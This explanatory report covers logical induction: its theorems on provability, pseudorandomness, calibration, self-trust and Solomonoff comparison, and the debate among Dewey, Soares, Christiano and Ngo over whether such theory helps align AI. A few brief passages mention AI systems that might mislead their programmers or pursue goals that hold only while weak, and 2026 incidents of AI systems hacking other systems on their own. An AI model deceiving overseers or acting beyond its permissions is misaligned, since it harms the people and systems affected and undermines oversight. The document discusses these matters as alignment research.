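The provability induction theorem delivers what *Inductive Coherence* had asked for. If a polynomial-time program writes out one theorem a day, with φₙ on day n, then Pₙ(φₙ), the price of φₙ on that day, approaches 1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. For example, if the proof of φₙ takes 2ⁿ days to appear, the proof of φ₃₀ arrives after almost three million years. From some day on, the market still prices each theorem close to $1 on the day the program writes it out.

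The trader behind this theorem waits for a φₙ that costs less than 95 cents, buys one share, and holds it until φₙ is proved. Then it repeats the process. It never has more than 95 cents at stake and gains at least 5 cents each time. The length of the waits doesn't matter, because exploitation has no deadline. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the result in 2016, compares such a sequence to the conjectures of Srinivasa Ramanujan, which were hard to prove but kept turning out to be true. A logical inductor would learn to assign high probability to his latest conjectures long before it could check them.

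Many patterns connect statements that are not all true. For example, a slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. Provability induction applies to the statement "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2", but not to the three statements "it is 0", "it is 1" and "it is 2". Another theorem shows that the prices of these three must add up to nearly $1. If they often added up to $1.05, a trader could sell one share of each, wait until exactly one paid out, and keep 5 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues extend this to any linear relation that a fast program can generate. If exactly three statements in each group of seven are true, the seven prices come to add up to about $3, even while the individual prices don't reveal which three are true.

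The 10% for a digit of pi comes from a theorem about sequences that look random to anyone with limited resources. Imagine a fast procedure that goes through the sequence and gives the ith statement a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, perhaps after looking at the market's prices. The weights must add up to infinity, so the procedure can't stop after a few picks. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every such procedure,

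(total weight of the true statements up to n) / (total weight of all statements up to n)

approaches p as n grows. In other words, no fast method can select a part of the sequence that is true more often than the rest. If the axioms settle each statement eventually, Pₙ(φₙ) then approaches p.

The paper's example uses the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. The nth statement is that digit number Ackermann(n, n) of pi is a 7. Suppose the market kept pricing these statements at 7 cents. A trader could keep buying them, with at most one share awaiting an answer. The trader chooses its purchases by a fast procedure that looks at prices, so if the digits are pseudorandom, 10% of the shares pay out. It gains 3 cents a share on average, forever. The theorem assumes, but does not prove, that the digits are hard to predict in this sense.

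A sequence containing only theorems is pseudorandom with frequency 1, because any selection from it is 100% true. Provability induction is therefore a special case of the theorem about random-looking sequences. This was a surprise because, according to MIRI, its researchers had found simple algorithms for recognising what is provable and others for recognising frequencies, but the two kinds seemed incompatible. Garrabrant arrived at logical induction while trying to do both at once.

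Calibration is hard to define here because even correct probabilities can look badly calibrated. Suppose statements come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and an unpredictable digit of pi decides whether all the statements in a cluster are true or all are false. The right probability for each new statement is 50%. Yet after the fourth cluster, at least 1,000 of the 1,111 statements so far share the same truth value, so a reasoner who said 50% every time looks badly calibrated. The calibration theorem therefore applies only when the share of true statements in a sequence settles to a limit. If a logical inductor keeps assigning about 80% to the statements in such a sequence, the limit is about 80%.

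### Statements that no proof will settle

Some statements never appear in the deductive process, and neither do their negations. By the non-dogmatism theorem, P∞(φ) is above 0 unless the axioms disprove φ, and below 1 unless they prove it.

Suppose the price of such a φ sank towards 0. A trader with one dollar could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, another for at most 12.5 cents, and so on, accumulating shares without limit while never spending more than its dollar. Since nothing ever refutes φ, there is always a plausible world in which each share is worth $1. Under the criterion, unlimited possible gains are exploitation even though the trader may never receive a cent, so the price cannot sink towards 0.

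A related theorem is that a logical inductor gives a positive limiting probability to any consistent list of statements that a program can generate, even an infinite one. The usual axioms of set theory form such a list. There are infinitely many of them, so a reasoner who gave each an independent 50% probability would give the whole list a probability of zero.

Such statements can also stand for observations. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal way to predict a sequence of bits from the bits so far. It uses a function M, the universal semimeasure, which gives some probability to every sequence that a program can produce, and more to simpler ones. It predicts as well as any computable method up to a constant amount of error, but no program can calculate it. To compare the two methods, add new symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on to the language, with no axioms about them, and read "b₁ is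 true" as "the first bit is 1". For every finite string of bits σ,

P∞(σ) > C × M(σ),

where C is a fixed positive number. However long the data, the logical inductor's limiting probability for what happened is never smaller than Solomonoff's by more than a constant factor.

The trader that enforces this also buys underpriced shares. Suppose M assigns a string a probability of 1/1,000 and the market assigns it only 1/8,000. The trader can buy 1,000 shares for 12.5 cents, and by M's probabilities they are worth a dollar on average. If no constant C existed, the trader could find shares that were more and more underpriced and make purchases of 50 cents, 25 cents, 12.5 cents and so on, each worth a dollar on average. After k purchases the portfolio is worth at least k dollars on average, so it must be worth at least that much for some sequence of bits.

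The reverse inequality fails for every constant, because a logical inductor gives positive probability to the set of complete extensions of Peano arithmetic and M cannot. MIRI presented logical induction as a counterpart to Solomonoff's theory that handles the logical questions Solomonoff's theory leaves out.

A logical inductor also gives conditional probabilities. The usual formula for the probability of φ given ψ divides the price of "φ and ψ" by the price of ψ. Early on, the market may price "φ and ψ" above ψ, even though it can't be more likely. Prices of 12 cents and 1 cent, for example, would give a conditional probability of 1,200%. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore cap the ratio at 100%. They prove that the resulting prices form a logical inductor for the original axioms plus ψ, so one can start with no axioms and add those of arithmetic later.

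### Beliefs about its own beliefs

Some statements of arithmetic are about the market's own prices. Suppose φ costs 75 cents today, and the statement "φ costs more than 70 cents today" costs 60 cents. A trader can see that the statement is true, buy it, and collect a dollar once the deductive process proves it. The introspection theorem rules out endless mistakes of this kind. For any sequence of statements φₙ that a fast program can write down, the price of "φₙ costs between a and b on day n" approaches $1 on days when φₙ's price is clearly inside the range and $0 on days when it is clearly outside. There is no guarantee close to the edges, because traders' orders must change continuously with prices and so can't switch abruptly at an edge. The prices of the self-referential sentences described earlier end up close to an edge, which is how a logical inductor avoids contradiction.

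The market's beliefs about its own future include an estimate of the later price of a statement φ. This estimate is today's price of a bundle containing one hundredth of a share in each of the statements "the later price of φ is above 0 cents", "above 1 cent", and so on up to "above 99 cents". If the later price turns out to be 80 cents, 80 of these statements are true and the bundle pays 80 cents. For a sequence of statements φₙ, the theorem states that the gap between today's price and the expected later price shrinks to zero. If φ cost 60 cents and the bundle 80, a trader could buy φ, sell the bundle and keep the 20-cent difference. On the later day, the trader would sell φ for exactly what it owed on the bundle.

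By the self-trust theorem, the market's probability for φ, given that it will later price φ above 95 cents, is in the long run at least about 95%, even if φ looks unlikely today. If the market offered that conditional bet at 80 cents, a trader could buy it and sell a claim that pays 95 cents under the same condition. If the condition held, the trader could then sell φ for more than 95 cents and cover the claim. The theorem uses a soft threshold because it would be false with a sharp one. For example, if φ means "my later price will be below 50 cents", then a later price of 50 cents or more makes φ false, and the reasoner should not defer to its later self. Self-trust was one of the less expected results, because Gödel's theorems strictly limit how far a formal system can trust its own proofs.

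### Where the case is weaker

"Met" in the table often means met in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues state desideratum 6 as a ban on extreme probabilities without proof, and then say that logical inductors break it. On any given day, LIA assigns a price of 0 to every statement that its firm doesn't trade. Setting all the prices on day 23 to 0 would also leave the market a logical inductor. The theorem guarantees only that such errors don't last. Whether that is useful to a reasoner with finite time is a separate dispute.

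Desideratum 13 had to fail, since no computable method can combine it with coherence in the limit. It also conflicts directly with non-dogmatism. "There is no proof of a contradiction from the Peano axioms" is a general law about proofs. If the axioms are consistent, every case of the law is true, so desideratum 13 requires a limiting probability of 1. But the axioms can't prove the law, so non-dogmatism requires a limit below 1. The logical inductor achieves a weaker result instead. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "no contradiction has a proof of f(n) symbols or fewer" approaches $1.

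Desiderata 16 and 17, which concern reasoning from false mathematical statements and using old evidence, remain partly open. In 1993 a mathematician could say what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, namely that certain unusual elliptic curves exist. Now that the theorem has been proved, strict logic allows any conclusion from its falsity. Before a proof appears, a logical inductor probably gives sensible answers to such questions, but its probability for the false statement goes to 0 in the limit, and no theorem covers the probabilities conditional on that statement. A logical inductor does get better at finding patterns in data it has already seen, but it finds them by running through every polynomial-time method, which does little to explain how Einstein came up with general relativity.

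The philosopher David Corfield thought desideratum 15 hid a larger gap. Nobody can direct a logical inductor to look for evidence about Goldbach's conjecture. In a comment on Yuan's essay, Corfield asked whether the source of a mathematician's reasoned belief in a conjecture wasn't one of the most interesting parts of the subject. One of his examples was the Poincaré conjecture. Experts had no consensus on it until William Thurston proposed a much broader conjecture that included it. Evidence for the broader conjecture then convinced them, although it had no direct bearing on Poincaré's. Corfield stressed analogy in particular. Leonhard Euler treated (sin x)/x as if it were a polynomial and so found the sum of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, long before anyone had a theorem to justify the step.

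Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the five MIRI researchers, replied that a logical inductor detects any analogy that a fast procedure can detect. If two sequences of hard statements concern different kinds of object but are usually true or false together, the price of each statement will approach that of its counterpart, except where the market has found a better predictor of the truth. The mathematician Mike Shulman doubted that many real analogies come as neatly matched lists. Benson-Tilsen agreed but added that if mathematicians make their creative leaps by some procedure, a polynomial-time trader could presumably use it too, which would make the prices at least as accurate as the mathematicians' guesses.

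This is a good answer on analogy, but it doesn't address Corfield's first complaint. It shows that the list contains a suitable trader, but not how to find that trader or apply it to a chosen problem. Yuan thought that how people use analogy is mostly a matter for cognitive science, while the paper is about how an ideal mathematician with limited computing power ought to reason. But such a mathematician would still have to choose what to think about.

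Even a market that used its final, perfect prices from day 1, with every theorem at $1 and every refutable statement at $0, would fail the criterion. On day n, a trader could buy n shares of a false statement whose refutation is still far off. The shares would cost nothing but would still be worth n dollars in some plausible world, so the trader's possible gains would have no limit.

Xu's *An Intuitive Guide to Garrabrant Induction* follows the paper in judging a market against one given deductive process. A commenter on the guide argued that the paper should instead have defined a universal version, in which a single method has to work for every deductive process. The commenter described a weaker criterion that accepts constant prices, and recalled an unpublished proof, mostly by Sam Eisenstat, that the weaker and original criteria are equivalent once both are universal. Under a universal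 definition the oddity would disappear, because a method that must work for every deductive process can't rely on knowing the answers in advance. LIA already takes the deductive process as an input and works for all of them, so the objection is to the definition and not to the main theorem.

A table in slides by Andrew Critch, one of the paper's five authors, shows another gap. It compares the logical inductor with the Bayesian reasoner of probability theory and the utility maximiser of economics. The other two have well-known axioms, but the table has only question marks in place of axioms for the logical inductor.

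### How people received it

Yuan presented the result in September 2016 at the n-Category Café, a group blog on mathematics and related fields, and was "excited about this circle of ideas". He hoped it might explain the informal probabilistic arguments that mathematicians make about conjectures, such as that there are no Fermat primes beyond those already known. Terence Tao and John Baez commented but did not assess the theorems. Tao mentioned a different approach by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, which did not yet have much of a rigorous framework. Baez recommended economists' work on bounded rationality, which takes into account the time and effort that thinking requires.

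The computer scientist Scott Aaronson also drew attention to the paper on his blog. In an online discussion of MIRI's finances that autumn, a critic remarked that the bloggers were former MIRI staff or people already in its sphere of influence, and believed that Yuan had once worked there. A MIRI employee replied that the institute was on good terms with Aaronson but, as far as he knew, had never worked with him. Aaronson was not a complete outsider, since he had commented on the paper and, according to the paper, one of his essays partly inspired its limit on computing power. The critic was right that this early praise was weak evidence of what the wider field thought.

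Better evidence came from Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, recounts that in 2016 the funder asked twelve anonymous reviewers, eight of them from outside the organisation, to assess three earlier MIRI papers. One was *Inductive Coherence*, which captured only half of what *Logical Induction* later achieved. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 that year despite strong reservations about its research agenda. The critic bet $1,000 at even odds that the next assessment would be no more favourable.

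In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half its budget. A machine learning researcher's very positive review of the work on logical induction strongly influenced the decision. The reviewer, whom Open Philanthropy did not name, was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in machine learning. The funder had previously found nobody comparable who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. It added that it would not normally make such a grant to any lab because of such a review alone. It also valued MIRI's long record of thinking about the risks of AI, and worried less than before that a large grant would look like an endorsement.

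The review persuaded Open Philanthropy that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". But Open Philanthropy wrote that the balance of its technical advisers' opinions "still leaves us skeptical of the value of MIRI's research".

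## The case that it does not describe the AI systems people build

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, gave the fullest explanation of that scepticism in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017). He doubted that engineers would learn much from mathematics of this kind about the advanced AI they were likely to build, though he disputed none of MIRI's theorems. He knew the material well for an outsider. According to Open Philanthropy, he had spent about 100 hours on MIRI's agenda by 2016. He and Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, were also the only reviewers to whom MIRI presented logical induction before the paper came out.

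Dewey was assessing highly reliable agent design as a whole, and logical induction belongs to only one of its four topics. But his main objection was to the "complete axiomatic approach" that the topics share. Each seeks axioms that fully describe some part of reasoning, chosen for their own appeal or for what follows from them. Logical induction fits this description well, since ten further properties follow from its one condition about traders.

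Dewey first put MIRI's case as well as he could. Advanced AI will have huge effects, and at some point people may no longer be able to intervene. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how a system should reason and decide will make many mistakes, and even a minor one could be catastrophic. They should therefore work out that account first, much as Maxwell and Turing did basic science that engineers later relied on. Dewey and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write a more detailed version of this case, but none of their attempts persuaded them. He agreed that the danger was real and that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying, but he was not convinced that better axioms would help.

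### Four reasons to doubt the axioms

Dewey could find no case in which anyone had used a complete axiomatic description to predict, explain or fix a fault in an AI system, or to design a system without the fault. The work most similar to MIRI's was Solomonoff's theory of prediction and AIXI, Marcus Hutter's definition of an ideal agent. AIXI uses Solomonoff's method to predict the results of each course of action, then takes the one with the highest expected reward. No program can compute it, and it did not seem to have been useful for real systems. Two very accomplished machine learning researchers did tell Dewey that AIXI inspired their work. He thought logical uncertainty might inspire people in the same way, but MIRI was claiming much more than that.

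He also gathered, from reading and talking to researchers, that relating the leading AI systems of the day to axioms of this sort would be extremely difficult. People who had tried had generally learned less than others did from experiments and other kinds of theory.

Dewey also worried about how much computation would be needed. Engineers would have to use approximations, which might still be too slow or might lose the properties that made the axioms attractive. Dewey had no evidence for this, but the worry applies especially to logical induction, because the proof that no trader can exploit LIA depends on its very slow search for prices. An engineer who replaced this search with something faster would need a new proof.

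Finally, a description can be correct but unhelpful. A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time. If it learns to predict the next item, one might describe it as a rough approximation of Solomonoff's method. Dewey doubted that this description would help anyone understand how the network works or how it might fail.

For these reasons, he put the chance that highly reliable agent design would apply to advanced AI at about 25%. Much of that 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would not look much like the machine learning of 2017.

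Dewey said that applying MIRI's theory to existing AI could change his mind. He thought an attempt would be very informative, and suggested that the theory might explain how systems such as AlphaGo could fail. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, has to deal with logical uncertainty all the time. The rules and the position on the board determine who wins under perfect play, but AlphaGo cannot search every line of play, so it has to estimate the answer.

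One of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers had already given an example of theory that does describe a working system, in a review that Soares reprinted. Q-learning is a method by which a program learns from experience how much each action is worth. It values a situation by the action that currently looks best, and this makes it too optimistic. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the program's estimate of each is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, independently of the other. At least one estimate is too high three times out of four, so the higher of the two averages

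0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.5.

Double Q-learning keeps two separate sets of estimates. It uses one set to choose the action and the other to estimate that action's value. In this example, that brings the average back to 0. The same correction improved the performance of neural networks. The adviser thought research of this kind was far more promising than MIRI's.

### The shortage of advocates

Dewey's next argument was that few AI researchers were enthusiastic. For its 2016 review, Open Philanthropy consulted seven computer science professors, a graduate student and four technical advisers. It concluded that the work they saw was roughly what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Dewey expected good basic science of AI to win over a reasonable number of outsiders, even if its style was unfamiliar. Other topics MIRI had proposed did attract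 researchers, including Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which worked on how to specify human values and on corrigibility, meaning an AI's willingness to accept correction. This made it harder to blame the lack of interest on MIRI's unusual way of writing.

Dewey himself gave the best counterexample, MIRI's work on decision theory. He was fairly sure it was a very significant step forward in philosophy, though few philosophers championed it, and he attributed their lack of support to social dynamics and poor communication. But he had spoken to a few philosophers who had studied the work seriously and thought highly of it, and he knew of no comparable group of AI researchers who had studied the rest of the agenda and thought highly of it.

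This argument is weakest for logical induction. Four of the five results in the review concerned logical uncertainty, but the outside experts never saw the most important one, because MIRI had asked the funder to keep it confidential. A leading machine learning researcher reviewed logical induction for the 2017 grant and was very positive about it. This was the kind of advocate Dewey had been looking for, but it was only one person.

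A commenter on Dewey's post pointed out that all four technical advisers either had a background in machine learning or favoured it as a route to alignment, and that two of them worked at OpenAI. Another commenter replied that nobody outside MIRI knew its work better than Christiano, who had started with MIRI's approach and later moved towards machine learning.

### Learning to reason from humans

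Dewey preferred an approach he called "learning to reason from humans", based largely on Christiano's writing. Most AI systems at the time learned to make decisions as a by-product of learning something else, such as how to earn a reward. Dewey wanted developers to train the reasoning itself to match what people demonstrate or approve of. A very harmful decision would then require a series of steps that people endorse. Developers could also train the system to recognise unfamiliar situations and check with people before acting.

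The system would not need to imitate people perfectly. Christiano argued that even a vague understanding of humans is enough to guess that they would not approve of an AI killing its user. A system that starts anywhere near the right interpretation of what people want will ask them and avoid manipulating them, which should bring it closer to that interpretation over time. Dewey wrote that he would be very surprised if nobody could apply some version of this approach to early advanced AI.

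Dewey was about 75% confident that other research, and this approach especially, was more promising than MIRI's. One reason he wasn't more confident was that parts of MIRI's programme, such as its work on logical uncertainty, which includes logical induction, might turn out to be necessary for making an AI's learned reasoning reliable. He thought this unlikely, but saw it as the main way MIRI's programme could become a prerequisite for his preferred approach.

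Dewey estimated that if highly reliable agent design reached a high level of maturity and people did relatively little other alignment research, it would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned systems around the time advanced AI first became possible. He lowered this to about 10% if people also did a reasonable amount of other research, which he thought would make the theory unnecessary in about half of the cases where it would otherwise have helped. He considered 10% the right figure for funding decisions, and thought it justified supporting MIRI at roughly its existing size, partly because few other funders would.

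The same commenter who had questioned the choice of advisers objected that Christiano's approach might look better only because fewer people had tried to find fault with it. Christiano accepted the basic point, but replied that his proposals were concrete enough to write as code, which made them easier to criticise, and that MIRI would face many of the same problems. He gave logical induction as one example. He argued that logical inductors have reliability problems similar to those of machine learning, so MIRI would have to solve them or find a different theory of induction.

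LIA gives influence to traders that have made money, whatever their programs contain. A trader that has bet correctly for 1,000 days may be programmed to do the opposite on day 1,001, and it can then distort prices until it has lost its winnings. The criterion allows this because the damage is finite. A neural network that performs well in training and then fails on unfamiliar inputs is dangerous for a similar reason.

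Christiano concluded that researchers should focus on difficulties common to both approaches before topics such as logical uncertainty. His comparison also suggests that the theory has more to do with machine learning than Dewey allowed. Christiano said that reliability problems in Solomonoff's theory might provide a good bridge between MIRI's work and the mainstream. The commenter concluded that an ideal with such a flaw is probably the wrong ideal and that theorists should look for a better one.

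### Soares's reply

Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, replied to Dewey in the comments. He agreed with most of Dewey's summary of the case for MIRI's research, but revised the claim about minor mistakes to refer to choices that seem small early in the design process and later make a system extremely hard to align. In the early 1970s, for example, the designers of the programming language C decided to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. Programs that miss the marker can run past the end of the text, which is still a major source of security holes. Soares did not think that advanced AI would need flawless code or a proof of safety. If a careful team failed, he expected that their system would most likely just not work, or that they would see it was misaligned and be unable to fix it.

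MIRI studied logical uncertainty to understand broadly how AI systems would reason, not to prevent any particular failure. Soares argued that any system that reasons realistically about the physical world will be uncertain both about facts and about what follows from them. He thought people would need to understand broadly how such a system reasons to ensure that it pursues the intended goals, and that this understanding would be particularly hard to improvise late in development.

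The objection that real AI does not prove theorems had come up a year earlier, in the reviews for Open Philanthropy. Soares agreed that practical advanced systems would "almost certainly not be logic-based". MIRI worked with logical sentences because mathematics already had good tools for stating claims such as "this program outputs 7". Real systems would use rules of thumb, but he argued that a rule of thumb probably won't work well if it approximates a method that wouldn't work.

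Soares thought AIXI was a poor precedent because it combined ideas that the field was already using, such as preferring simpler hypotheses and searching through a tree of possible actions, and combining them added little. He preferred to compare MIRI's research with the basic theory of Shannon, Turing and Bayes. But if AIXI had little influence because it offered little that was new, logical induction should have had more, since it achieved a combination of properties that no earlier method had.

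Soares's main analogy was with Bayesian justifications in machine learning. A textbook example shows what these can do. Engineers who fit a model to data often add a penalty for large weights, so that they minimise

(sum of squared errors) + λ × (sum of squared weights).

With the right λ, this is the same as choosing the most probable weights given the data, for someone who expected the weights to be close to zero. In the simplest case,

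λ = (variance of the noise in the data) / (variance of the weights expected beforehand).

An engineer can use this formula to see what the penalty assumes and when to make it larger, even though the training program never applies Bayes' theorem. Soares expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in similar ways, but he gave no example in his reply. Logical induction would have an equivalent success if it explained or corrected a practical method for reasoning with limited computing time.

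Soares had also said that MIRI often focuses on categories of failure that are easy to foresee. Dewey asked which ones any of this research addressed. Logical uncertainty, he pointed out, looked like a case where MIRI was explicitly not using concrete failures to decide what to work on. A further reply from MIRI's side listed three kinds of failure:

- a system might favour extreme solutions;
- it might pursue a goal that matches the intended one only while the system is weak;
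- it might have reasons to mislead its programmers.

The reply added that a research problem usually has no simple link to a particular failure, and that better understanding should help with many failures at once. This explains MIRI's strategy but does not answer Dewey's question about logical uncertainty. Without such a link, the strategy is also hard to test, because nobody can check whether the theory has fixed the problem it was meant to fix.

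In the 2016 reviews, Soares agreed that work like double Q-learning was valuable, but he expected the machine learning community to do it without MIRI. He thought his real disagreement with the advisers was over whether dedicated research could change how people build AI as much as the move from expert systems (programs made of hand-written rules) to deep learning did, and whether safety required such a change.

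### The forecasts in late 2026

Advanced AI did come from machine learning. Christiano had called AI with general abilities "prosaic AGI" if it was built without any fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, writes in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026) that events have vindicated the intuition behind the term. By Dewey's own reasoning, his 25% should now be lower, because much of it depended on advanced AI looking different. Open Philanthropy's advisers agreed in 2016 that MIRI's agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years, ten of which have now passed.

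Dewey was also right about training on human data and feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Ngo traces the method from toy experiments to OpenAI's InstructGPT and then ChatGPT. People preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to answers from a 175-billion-parameter model without this training.

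The method spread more widely than the safety argument behind it. Dewey's confidence depended on people endorsing each step of the reasoning, but a person who rates a finished answer may never check the steps. Ngo makes a related complaint that Christiano's theory relied heavily on the safety of imitating people, while OpenAI's experiments added training on human ratings because it performed better. The success of human feedback therefore doesn't show that the approach Dewey described would have been safe.

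Alignment is still imperfect. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, a March 2026 post on the blog Windows on Theory, describes models as becoming better aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes. In August 2026, Ngo pointed to a series of incidents in which AI systems had hacked other systems on their own. Dewey had expected some informative failures to come early, and they did. He also thought that alignment researchers would notice if the failures called for a theory like MIRI's. Most have not concluded that such a theory is needed, which could mean either that it is unnecessary or that they have missed the connection.

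Soares's forecasts have a mixed record. He was right that advanced systems would not be logic-based, and he and the advisers both expected that, by default, nobody would have a principled understanding of how those systems reason. He had also hoped that basic research might change which kind of AI came first, but it did not. The continuing failures are consistent with his claim that alignment is very hard without such an understanding, but also with the possibility that ordinary engineering works and needs more time. If some understanding is missing, it may not be the kind that logical induction provides.

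Nobody can check Dewey's 20% and 10% estimates against outcomes, because both are conditional on highly reliable agent design reaching maturity, which has not happened. The 20% estimate is also conditional on people doing little other alignment research.

Ngo once had doubts similar to Dewey's. In September 2018, according to *Something like realism about rationality*, he introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" for the belief that intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, but no biologist can write a simple equation for an organism's fitness, because it depends on the whole organism and its surroundings. If intelligence is like fitness, a short list of axioms will leave out most of what matters in a real system. Ngo was sceptical of the belief, and was fairly dismissive of agent foundations during his first five years in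 AI safety.

He now works on agent foundations himself. In *What just happened* (2026), he criticises Dewey by name for relying on the taste of AI researchers who did not yet take the risks of advanced AI seriously. The criticism is only partly fair. Many machine learning researchers did dismiss the idea of human-level AI, so their lack of interest in one theory about it is weak evidence about that theory's value. But Dewey gave the most weight to evidence from the four technical advisers, who took the risks seriously.

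Ngo's stronger argument separates the prediction about prosaic AGI from the research strategy that came with it. Engineers can build an AI without understanding intelligence, but other people may still need that understanding to align it. He hopes to use agent foundations this way, to help align neural networks that companies would build anyway. In the comments, someone who had contributed to agent foundations from early on disagreed. They saw little connection between the field and aligning present AI, and called it "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy". Another commenter doubted that intelligence is simple enough for a theory like those in physics. Ngo replied that people could have said the same about motion and life before Newton and Darwin, though he conceded that some fields have stayed messy. His examples show that a simple theory of intelligence is possible, but somebody would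 still have to connect it to neural networks, which Dewey had been told would be extremely difficult.

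## The case that its value lies in clearer concepts

Dewey looked for an AI system that someone had designed, explained or repaired with the help of a complete set of axioms, and found none. Some admirers of logical induction think this is the wrong way to judge its value. They never expected engineers to build a logical inductor, and they value the result because it clarifies the idea of good reasoning.

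*My take on agent foundations*, a post from 2018, gives a short version of this view. It says many people mistakenly thought MIRI wanted to build an advanced AI out of a decision theory module, a logical induction module and so on, though its author had not checked this interpretation with MIRI. The post predicts that any such attempt would fail. On this account, the criterion is what matters in logical induction. LIA, which critics had called hopelessly slow, served mainly to prove that some program can meet the criterion. Earlier lists of desirable properties came with no such proof, and several reasonable-looking combinations had turned out to be impossible. A safe advanced AI would probably satisfy the criterion without resembling LIA. It could even consist of neural networks that nobody can interpret, because a theorem about how a system behaves does not require readable parts.

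The post also claims that the criterion captures exactly what it means for a reasoner not to get stuck forever in an "epistemic pit". For example, a reasoner would be stuck if it kept assigning 80% probability to an easily recognised kind of statement that is true 90% of the time. Traders could exploit any such habit, so a reasoner that meets the criterion eventually escapes every pit of this sort.

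Meeting the logical induction criterion guarantees that a reasoner avoids permanent, detectable mistakes, but a reasoner can fail it without making one. For example, a market with perfect prices from the first day would fail the criterion.

The post also expressed the hope that people could use the criterion to verify real systems, by replacing the vague question "will this reasoner get permanently stuck?" with the exact question "does it satisfy the criterion?" A commenter replied that conceptual clarity was a key motivation for MIRI's work but formal verification was not. The commenter compared AI researchers to people who want to build a space rocket before anyone has invented calculus or orbital mechanics. They might eventually get something off the planet by trial and error. Calculus would mainly help them understand what they were doing, and only secondarily let them check each part.

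This more modest aim is easier to defend, since no program can decide in general whether another program satisfies the criterion. But the comparison with rockets also sets a high standard. Orbital mechanics made engineers less confused, and it also let them calculate how much fuel to load and when to fire the engine.

### Four ways such a theory might help

People have defended MIRI's research on several grounds without always saying which. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) separates four of them. The paper cites logical induction only as an example of the research, so the last column of this table, which applies the four grounds to logical induction, is this report's addition.

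| Way of helping | Claim | What logical induction could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | The research has some value for AI safety, whether or not other research has more | An exact description of some mistakes that a reasoner could make forever |
| Deconfusion | People must become less confused about minds and reasoning before they can align advanced AI | A definition of good reasoning about unproved statements, with proof that a program can meet it |
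| Precise specification | A precise theory will let people build at least one advanced AI that they understand | A complete design for a reasoner, but one that is far too slow and has no method for choosing actions |
| Prediction | A precise theory will predict roughly what any agent will do, whatever its design | Long-run predictions about reasoners that satisfy the criterion, but not about other systems |

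Logical induction is a long way from making either precise specification or prediction possible. Precise specification requires people to understand only one advanced AI, whose design they may choose to suit the theory, while prediction requires a theory that works for every system, including those that companies build by methods nobody understands.

Deconfusion is a better fit for logical induction. In 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote that any technique people could adapt for a safe AI would probably have a very simple core, perhaps three paragraphs long, and that the complicated parts would not carry over. His example was Judea Pearl's work on cause and effect, in which a simple idea supports a large body of difficult theorems. Logical induction's criterion is a core of this kind, and it could be kept without the search for prices, the loss caps or the list of traders.

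However, proponents of deconfusion, as Rice and Manheim define it, hold that alignment is hopeless without it. This is a much stronger claim than that clear concepts are useful. Logical induction could have clarified something without being necessary for alignment.

Richard Ngo objected in 2020 that other research, such as work on the safety of machine learning, might remove confusion just as well. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought there were too many steps between a theory of rationality and a safe system. He distinguished theories that other theories can be built on from those that only help locally, as an analogy does. Economics has tried to build the first kind by deriving markets from individual preferences, and inflation and recessions from markets. Shah expected MIRI's theories to always be the second kind, and so too imprecise to help with alignment.

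The number of steps matters even if each step is plausible. Suppose a clearer concept has to change which questions researchers ask, their answers have to change a design, and the new design has to be safer. If each step has a 50% chance of following from the last, the chance of all three is 0.5³, or about 13%. Showing that the first step succeeded requires an example of a concept that became clearer.

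### Changing one's mind without new evidence

The best example is Abram Demski's *Radical Probabilism* (2020), which uses logical induction to argue that a rational person may change their beliefs without learning any new fact. Demski had proposed a process for approaching coherent probabilities in 2012, before logical induction, and later worked at MIRI.

The usual Bayesian view is that all rational changes of belief come from evidence. A person who learns E replaces their probability for A with their earlier probability for A given E. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey called this view dogmatic probabilism and named his alternative radical probabilism.

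The usual argument for the Bayesian view is another Dutch book. Suppose someone gives A a probability of 60% given E, but plans to give it 70% after learning E. A bookmaker buys a ticket on A from them for 60 cents, with the sale cancelled if E is false. If E is true, the bookmaker sells the ticket back for 70 cents and makes 10 cents. A small side bet against E ensures that the bookmaker also profits if E is false.

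The bookmaker has to know the plan in advance to tell whether to buy or sell. The argument therefore shows only that people who know how they will react to evidence should plan to react by Bayes' rule. Someone thinking about a hard mathematical problem doesn't know how they will react, because they haven't finished thinking.

Jeffrey's own rule allows a first step away from Bayes. Let B be "this large number is prime" and A be some conjecture about the same number. A quick test, which is good but not conclusive, raises the probability of B from 50% to 60%. Jeffrey's rule multiplies every case in which B is true by 60/50 and every other case by 40/50. With the figures that Demski uses, this gives:

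| Case | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | 30% | 36% |
| Only B true | 20% | 24% |
| Only A true | 20% | 16% |
| Neither true | 30% | 24% |
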